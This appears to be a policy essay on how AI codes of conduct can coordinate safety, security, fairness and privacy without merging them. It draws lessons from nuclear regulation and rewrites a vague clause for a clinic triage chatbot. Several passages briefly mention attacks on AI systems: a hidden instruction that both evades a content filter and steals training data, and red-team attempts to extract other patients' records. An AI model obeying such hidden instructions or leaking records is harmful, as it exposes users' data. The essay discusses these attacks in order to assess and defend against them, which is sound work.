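Qi and colleagues argue that anyone managing AI risk must explicitly cover both safety and security. If academics call for "AI safety" rules and mean security too, policymakers who use the term more narrowly may unintentionally leave security out. Funding can also separate the two. One US National Science Foundation programme funded research on safe learning systems but excluded work on protecting them from adversaries, which a defence agency funded separately.

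Watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-generated text or images, are an example of why legislators should hear from both safety and security specialists. Most people have no reason to remove a watermark, so it can reduce accidental confusion about what is real, but a determined forger can often remove it. A legislator who hears only from safety specialists may expect watermarks to stop forgers, and one who hears only from security specialists may dismiss a useful measure.

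Qi and colleagues warn, however, that conflating safety and security can push one aside, and that each needs its own expertise. They argue for considering both explicitly, not for merging them, and that position is compatible with separate tests.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) goes further and recommends a single framework. It notes that an attacker may use one hidden instruction both to get past a content filter and to steal training data. If separate teams deal with the two effects, neither may realise that it is seeing half of one attack. The warnings OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face break-in are a similar case.

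Cisco sells AI security products, and its report gives its own framework full marks on all seven criteria it chose, while none of the four alternatives gets full marks on more than one. The argument about linked attacks is still sound. Even this framework lists technical attacks separately from its 25 categories of harmful content, so it covers both in one structure without applying a single test to everything.

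Separate processes also duplicate work. Suppose each of the four duties requires ten days to describe a system, its data and its users, and five days of specialist testing. Four separate assessments would take 60 days, while four that shared one description would take 30. The 30 days saved would be more than 1% of a ten-person company's working year, but trivial for a company with thousands of staff. A code that required four unconnected processes would therefore favour large companies. All of the saving comes from sharing the description, so a small company would gain nothing further by merging the test results.

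### How nuclear power coordinates safety and security

The nuclear industry has dealt with this problem for decades. Nuclear safety aims to prevent accidents and protect people from radiation, while nuclear security aims to stop theft, sabotage and unauthorised access. Countries negotiated separate treaties on them, including the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, opened for signature in 1980, and the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety.

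Separating safety from security had practical advantages. Qi and colleagues note that American officials often found it easier to share safety techniques with other countries than security techniques, because security details could expose weaknesses at home. To share one without the other, they had to specify which they meant, especially in Russian, which, like Chinese, uses one word for both.

But safety and security specialists work on the same buildings. A door must let staff out and firefighters in during a fire, and it should keep intruders out during an attack. Engineers have to decide beforehand whether a power cut will leave its electric lock open or shut. A door that opens freely from the inside but sets off an alarm and brings a guard meets most of both needs. However, a thief on the staff could start a fire and walk out with nuclear material, so guards may need to check people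 at the assembly point.

Aviation shows what can happen when such a conflict goes unresolved. After the September 2001 attacks, airlines strengthened cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used one of these doors to lock the captain out and deliberately crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board.

Nuclear regulators have responded by coordinating the two fields without merging them. Since 2009, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required power plants to assess how a planned change could affect both safety and security before they make it. If a plant finds a conflict, it must tell the relevant staff and take steps to maintain both. In 2010, an expert group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency published a report on how safety and security interact at power plants. The agency has more recently suggested that the safety and security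 communities would benefit from sharing more knowledge.

Not all of this carries over to AI. A nuclear plant needs a licence, and a regulator can shut it down, whereas a company that signs a voluntary code faces neither constraint. The world has only a few hundred nuclear power plants, and they change slowly, but a developer may update a model every few weeks and thousands of companies may build on it. Nuclear specialists can compare many dangers by the radiation people would receive, but AI has no such common measure.

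The biggest difference may be that nuclear safety and security ultimately protect people from the same harm. Fairness and privacy often protect different people from different harms, so their advocates have less reason to agree. The rule about assessing changes in advance still transfers well, because it only requires someone to measure the effect on each duty, without a common unit.

### Four ways to coordinate without merging

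A company could run one risk process, with a shared description of each system, but give each duty its own named owner and its own test for passing. Under Commitment 8 of the European code, companies assign people by function, such as oversight or assurance. Assigning an owner to each subject would make it clear whom to ask about discrimination, for example. The main cost is staff. There is also a risk that an owner who can't delay a release becomes a convenient person to blame. In a small company, one person could own two duties as long as the results were kept separate.

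Auditors could state a separate conclusion for each duty, as they do for each obligation under the Digital Services Act, and assign each duty its own AI Assurance Level. This would require auditors with four kinds of expertise and give readers more to read than a single grade would.

A minimum threshold for each duty would stop a company from making up for poor privacy with good security, which an average score allows. The results on language models suggest that developers should retest all four duties after any significant change, even one meant to improve only one of them. The drawback of strict minimums is that they would block a privacy measure that protects millions of people if it put fairness just below its threshold.

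For that reason, companies also need to record their decision whenever they trade one duty against another. The record should include:

- the conflict, and which people would gain or lose
- the alternatives considered, and the measured effect of each on both duties
- who made the decision, and whether either owner objected
- when the company will review it

These records take time to write, and a claimant's lawyers might later use them to show that the company knew about a danger, so some companies will write as little as possible. A regulator could reduce this problem by giving credit for candid records, but couldn't remove it while victims remain free to sue, as they should be.

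### One vague clause, rewritten

Suppose a ten-person company sells clinics a chatbot that tells patients whether they need urgent care. Its code of conduct contains one promise: "We will make sure our assistant is safe, secure and trustworthy." It could replace that promise with four:

- Before each major release, the medical director will have two outside doctors review the assistant's answers to 1,000 typical questions. The company will not release it if any answer could lead to serious injury.
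- Before each major release and every six months, the head of engineering will hire a tester who has an ordinary patient's account and makes 500 attempts to see other patients' records. The assistant fails if any attempt succeeds.
- Before each major release, the product manager will test the assistant on 2,000 urgent cases, each written once in fluent and once in limited English. The share of cases it misses must not differ by more than two percentage points.
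- The data protection officer will list every use of patients' messages and its legal basis, and delete messages after 30 days. Each year an outside auditor will check the list and search for older messages. The company fails if it finds an unlawful use or an overdue message.

These clauses are easier to criticise than the original, which is an advantage. If the doctors find no dangerous answers in 1,000, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence, because 0.997^1,000 is about 0.05). With 10,000 patient questions a week, that could mean 30 dangerous answers. A clinic could do this calculation and demand a larger test, but it couldn't do the same with the promise to be "safe", which includes no figures.

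The clauses also depend on each other. Without the safety clause, the fairness clause would allow the assistant to miss half of all urgent cases, as long as it missed them evenly.

Suppose the head of engineering suspects that someone has been trying to steal records, spreading the attempts over several months, and wants to keep all messages for 90 days. That would break the privacy clause. The two owners could agree to delete messages after 30 days but keep a count of each account's suspicious requests for 90 days. The count is still personal data, so the data protection officer would add it to the list of uses. If the owners couldn't agree, the chief executive would decide and record the reasons, because neither owner should settle a dispute about their own duty.

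### Would this become box-ticking?

The main objection to these designs is that companies would do only what the tests require. The medical director could choose easy questions, and the owners could sign forms without reading them. In an extreme example, at least one audit under New York's hiring law used applicant scores produced by a random number generator. Precise tests can also draw effort away from whatever they don't measure, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

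Part of the answer is to make the tests harder to prepare for. Outsiders could choose the questions, keep them secret and change them each time. An auditor could pick a few of the recorded trade-offs and repeat the measurements. Asking whether a test has ever delayed a release would also help. A company that has passed every test on 50 releases has either excellent products or tests that are too easy, and an auditor should find out which.

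A company should also keep a general duty to deal with any other serious risk it discovers. This duty would be vague and a breach would be hard to prove, but no list of tests will cover every risk. It works better alongside the four specific clauses than in place of them, because a company that misses a specific target can't use the general duty as an excuse.

Cost is a harder problem for small companies. A company of ten could hardly pay outside doctors and a security tester for every weekly update, which is why the clauses above apply mostly to major releases. But minor changes can have side effects too, so the company could check every update with cheap automated versions of the safety, security and fairness tests and a search for overdue messages. It could then pay for the full tests when any of these checks shows a marked change. It would still need the full tests at regular intervals,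 because the automated tests would miss some problems, just as direct requests for private data missed some in the experiments by Meng and colleagues.
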